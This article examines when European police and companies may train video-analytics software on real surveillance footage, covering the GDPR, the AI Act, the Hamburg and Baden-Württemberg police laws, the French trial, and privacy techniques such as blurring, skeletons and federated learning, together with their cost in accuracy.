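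Between full tests, staff could stage three unannounced events a month. If the system detects all 36 in a year, the results support a claim that its miss rate is below 10%. The count restarts from zero after an update.

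## Who may use real surveillance footage for training?

In the European Union, training software on surveillance footage requires a legal basis, and permission to film a place doesn't automatically provide one. Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg have written such a basis into their police laws. In its 2024 trial, France let police and transport operators run video analytics but not collect footage to improve the software.

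### Why the most useful footage is hard to get

Footage from deployed cameras shows identifiable passers-by who did not agree to appear in a training set, and nobody can realistically ask them all. Fraunhofer IOSB, the German research institute that develops the behaviour-recognition software used in Mannheim and Hamburg, writes in *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy* that training data from public spaces "practically do not exist for data protection reasons".

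The events of interest are also rare. The reported rate in Hamburg's 2023 test was about one relevant incident every eight days. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples from one square would take about 22 years. If 10,000 people crossed the square each day, the cameras would film about 80,000 crossings for every incident. Staff also have to save footage quickly, because many systems soon delete it. Mannheim's project overwrites its recordings after 72 hours.

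Hard negatives are much easier to find, but the ones that could do most to reduce false alerts are images of people the software has wrongly flagged. Training on them means keeping footage of people who did nothing wrong.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers shops, railways, schools and most other camera operators outside law enforcement. An operator that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether two purposes are compatible depends on how closely they are linked, what the people filmed could expect, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences and the safeguards. A shop that films to deter theft can argue that training its own theft detector serves the same purpose, but a vendor that wants the clips to improve a product it sells to other shops has a weaker argument.

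A vendor that handles footage for a customer is usually a "processor", which works on the customer's instructions. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) discusses a processor that answers telephone calls for doctors' practices in its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. The company may not simply use callers' data to train its own AI. The same GDPR article applies to a company that hosts camera footage.

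Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which each country implements in its own laws. In Germany, the federal states regulate how the police prevent crime and danger. Golla and Korenke (2026), in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*, explain that police may process sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, only if this is "strictly necessary". Hamburg's lawmakers took this to mean there is no reasonable alternative. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice added criteria, including the seriousness of the crime, but Golla and Korenke say these have not yet influenced how Hamburg's law is understood.

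Video of a face counts as biometric data under these rules only if it has undergone technical processing that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. But even without such processing, video can reveal other sensitive facts, for example by showing someone at a political rally.

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to use real footage. It requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the place and setting in which the system will work. Because software can be much less accurate at a new site, developers may struggle to meet that requirement without footage from similar cameras. But the act does not give them a general right to such footage, so they still need a legal basis under data protection law.

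| Rule | Main duty for training footage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A legal basis and a compatible purpose | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| Police data directive | A basis in national law, and strict necessity for sensitive data | National laws due by 6 May 2018; Hamburg's dates from December 2019 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | 2 August 2026 in the original act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses |

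The last row doesn't cover every video analytics product. The act's list of high-risk uses includes remote facial identification and safety components for road traffic or electricity supply. A system that only counts people or detects abandoned bags may fall outside that list.

### France renews its trial on the same terms

Suppliers in the French trial delivered models that were already trained. According to the Comité d'évaluation, users could adjust the settings, but collecting footage to improve the models fell outside the legal framework. This spared passengers from having their images reused for training, but it also prevented SNCF from using its false alerts as hard negatives.

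The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics did not relax this rule. *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Riotton, 2025), a paper for the National Assembly's law committee, describes the bill as renewing the trial on the same terms until the end of 2027. The Senate had made two changes to that part of the bill, neither of which concerns training footage. It let more local government staff see the alerts under the supervision of a municipal police officer, and it established the evaluation committee's independence.

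Riotton wants the next tests held in the French Alps, where some Olympic events cover large outdoor areas. She suggests testing at the 2026 G7 summit in Évian and the 2027 cycling world championships in Haute-Savoie. Detectors often lose accuracy in snow, in glare and at long distances, but users will be able to adjust little besides the settings unless suppliers obtain suitable footage elsewhere.

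### Hamburg trains on its own squares

Hamburg's police have monitored Hansaplatz by video since 2019 and added behaviour-recognition software there in 2023. They have monitored Hachmannplatz since 2024 and added the software there in 2025. Fraunhofer IOSB had originally trained the software on video from Mannheim. In the Hamburg trial, officers often saw no danger in the scenes it flagged, and the police concluded that it raised too many false alarms.

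The excess alerts look like a result of domain shift, but the evidence is weak. The police attributed them to the limited test environment and to evaluating the system only with spot checks. HmbBfDI gives no false alarm rate, so it will be hard to tell how much retraining helps unless the police publish the rate from before retraining began.

The police then decided to train the software on Hamburg footage. The city had previously bought only pre-trained systems, and in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the commissioner objected that training on residents' data was a new dimension of intrusion that existing law did not cover. The city's parliament responded in January 2025 by adding section 37a to the police data law, which expressly covers training and testing IT systems. The commissioner welcomed the section as urgently needed and said it gives the police and the people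 affected more legal certainty.

Under the new project, police select and save scenes from the live monitoring, such as those with unusual weather, difficult light or false detections. They send these clips to Fraunhofer IOSB, where a few security-checked employees can use them on a protected network. The first transfer took place on 8 January 2026. The institute expected to keep the footage until the project ended, probably in August 2026, because it planned to adapt the software in stages.

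The commissioner reviewed access, storage, deletion and possible discrimination, and found no decisive objection. The police had supplied the necessary documents only after repeated requests, so the commissioner did not have complete information until August 2025.

Another concern was whether someone could recover images of passers-by from the trained model. Fraunhofer IOSB said this was practically impossible because the model stores only abstract parameters and Hamburg's footage is a very small part of the training data. That is plausible, but it is the developer's own claim, and the commissioner does not describe an independent attempt to extract images. Even a small share of the data can also strongly affect a model if training gives it extra weight, and local footage is often added for that effect.

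People on the squares are supposed to learn about the training from QR codes on site. Getting more information may be difficult, because Hamburg's police can refuse a request for access if they cannot search the data automatically, the person cannot help them find it, and the effort would be disproportionate. Golla and Korenke describe this as a general exception, but a request from an unnamed passer-by who may appear in a few saved clips could easily meet its conditions.

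### Baden-Württemberg and the option of unaltered data

Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Mannheim, went further in writing the conditions into law. The government's September 2025 bill, *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), added a section 57a to the police law. It lets police use personal data they already hold to develop, train, test, validate and monitor IT products, as far as this is necessary. The bill gives two main examples of necessity:

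1. The police need unaltered data.
2. Anonymising or pseudonymising the data is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The state's data protection commissioner had objected to the first of these in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2025), an opinion on an earlier draft. Because the two conditions are alternatives, police who say they need unaltered data never have to consider whether they could anonymise it. The commissioner wanted police to consider anonymisation every time and skip it only if the effort would be disproportionate.

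This objection is sound because developers can nearly always say that unaltered images are better for training. A stricter rule could require them to train one model on altered images and another on the originals, and to use the originals only if the difference in accuracy matters.

The government accepted some of the commissioner's other advice. The September bill requires protection against unauthorised access to transferred data and aligns its wording more closely with the AI Act. But the government kept both alternatives, and section 57a does not include the commissioner's proposed approval process, which would have involved data protection officials from an early stage.

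The police may also send the data to private companies, but only if the people handling it are public officials or have a formal duty of secrecy. The section forbids discriminatory algorithms and requires the method to be traceable as far as technically possible. One of the government's aims is to make the police less dependent on foreign products, especially those from outside Europe. The state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, passed the act on 12 November 2025.

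Berlin has considered a similar provision. *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, Botta's expert opinion for the city's parliament, examines whether AI training is consistent with the original purpose of the data and, separately, when the EU directive permits a change of purpose.

Banning discriminatory algorithms is easier than checking for them. Hamburg's commissioner found no potential for discrimination in how the clips were labelled, but a system trained on fairly labelled clips can still have different error rates for different groups. To compare false alerts between ethnic groups, testers would have to record people's apparent ethnicity, which is sensitive data. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

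### Footage that escaped its original purpose

The DukeMTMC dataset is an example of how hard it is to withdraw footage after releasing it. In 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed people on campus with eight cameras for 85 minutes. The dataset contained more than two million frames and over 2,700 people. It became a standard test for following a person from one camera to another, and its users included researchers at surveillance companies.

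Duke took the dataset offline in 2019, after journalists and the artist Adam Harvey drew attention to how others were using it. The university found that the team had filmed outdoors instead of indoors and released the data without the agreed restrictions, both departures from the study its ethics board had approved. Copies and derived versions continued to circulate, and researchers kept publishing results based on them. Hamburg's arrangement, in which one institute holds the clips on a closed network, makes such spread less likely, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

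A company that trains on footage without permission may lose the model as well as the footage. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of using customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. It also alleged that Ring had let employees and hundreds of contract workers in Ukraine watch private recordings. Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

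Labelling often exposes footage to more people, because vendors hire outside workers to draw and check the boxes around objects. In late 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Flock Safety, the licence-plate camera company, had used freelance workers abroad, some of them in the Philippines, to label material from its American cameras. This case doesn't show how common the practice is across the industry, but a customer can ask a vendor who sees the footage, in which country, and whether the vendor uses it to train models for anyone else.

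### What privacy measures cost in accuracy

Blurring faces often does little harm to training. A person 36 pixels tall has a head about 5 pixels high, so a person detector can learn little from the face. Even with ordinary photographs, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found that hiding faces reduced overall classification accuracy by no more than about 1%. Altering the whole body does much more harm. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, found that crude methods such as blurring or masking bodies substantially reduced the performance of models trained on the images, while replacing faces with realistic artificial ones reduced it very little.

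People can still be identified in footage after their faces are blurred. Re-identification and gait recognition can pick out a person without a visible face, and anyone who knows where and when a clip was filmed may easily recognise the people in it.

Skeleton data removes much more. The software estimates the position of the body and limbs, then classifies the movement from those points alone. The common set of 17 points gives 34 coordinates per person in each frame. The effect on accuracy depends on the action. In *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, Yan, Xiong and Lin (2018) tested their method on web videos of 400 kinds of action. It was right 30.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a model that used the full images. On 30 actions defined mainly by body movement, it reached 72.4%, compared with 70.4% for full images.

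Skeletons leave out objects, so they may be enough to detect punches and kicks but not abandoned bags or guns. Software also has to find a person's limbs to make a skeleton, which is difficult when the person is 36 pixels tall. Although Fraunhofer IOSB's method uses skeletons, Hamburg's police send the institute video clips. A developer needs the video to find out why the software misread a scene, for example because it placed an arm wrongly in poor light.

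Training on the operator's premises keeps the footage there and need not reduce accuracy at that site. The computing is often manageable, and Paul and colleagues needed only one consumer graphics card. The main drawback is that the vendor cannot combine footage from many customers, which matters for a model that has to work at new sites. In pedestrian tests by Hasan and colleagues, more varied training data removed much of the performance loss on unfamiliar images.

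Federated learning tries to combine the benefits. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own footage and sends back only the updated weights. A central server then averages them:

w = Σ_k (n_k ÷ N) × w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is the number of images at that site, and N is the total across all sites. Averaging works best when the sites' images are similar, but cameras differ in what they film. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, found that accuracy fell by up to about 55% when each participant had images of only one class. On one image set, sharing a common set equal to 5% of the data recovered about 30 percentage points. Real cameras rarely differ that much, so the loss for a group of railway stations would probably be smaller.

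Federated learning leaves some privacy and security risks. Weight updates can reveal information about the images used to compute them, and a compromised site can send harmful updates to the shared model. Someone still has to label each site's footage.

### Fewer false alerts, more reasons to film

The best argument for allowing training is that it could reduce false alerts, which affect real people, as one did at Kenwood High School. Suppose a city's software causes officers to check ten innocent people a day, and training on 200 saved clips halves that number. The city would avoid about 1,825 needless checks a year, but would have to keep images of perhaps a few thousand passers-by for several months. Many people would consider that reasonable, but a city can justify it only by measuring false alerts before and after training.

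More accurate software could also reduce how much footage humans view. Fraunhofer IOSB suggests that a reliable system could pixelate all live images and show them clearly only when it flags a scene. This would give most passers-by more privacy, but the software would have to miss very few incidents, because operators would be less likely to notice a fight that it failed to detect.

The opposing argument is that better software makes surveillance more useful and therefore more widespread. Euro Security's *Germany* reports that an amendment to Baden-Württemberg's data protection law allowed more video surveillance in public spaces and regulated AI training by public bodies. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the French system, as tested, did not harm civil liberties, but it also discussed fears that the trial was a first step towards more intrusive systems. A model trained to recognise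 punches can later be retrained to recognise begging or sleeping on a bench, and the archive may already contain the footage needed.

Mannheim's experience suggests that collecting training data should not count as a reason to film. The city ran an earlier camera system from 2001 to 2007 and had to switch it off when crime in the monitored areas fell so far that the legal basis for filming no longer applied. If collecting training data did count, the police could keep such cameras running after the original reason had gone. Baden-Württemberg's section 57a covers only data that the police already hold, so it does not by itself justify keeping a camera on.
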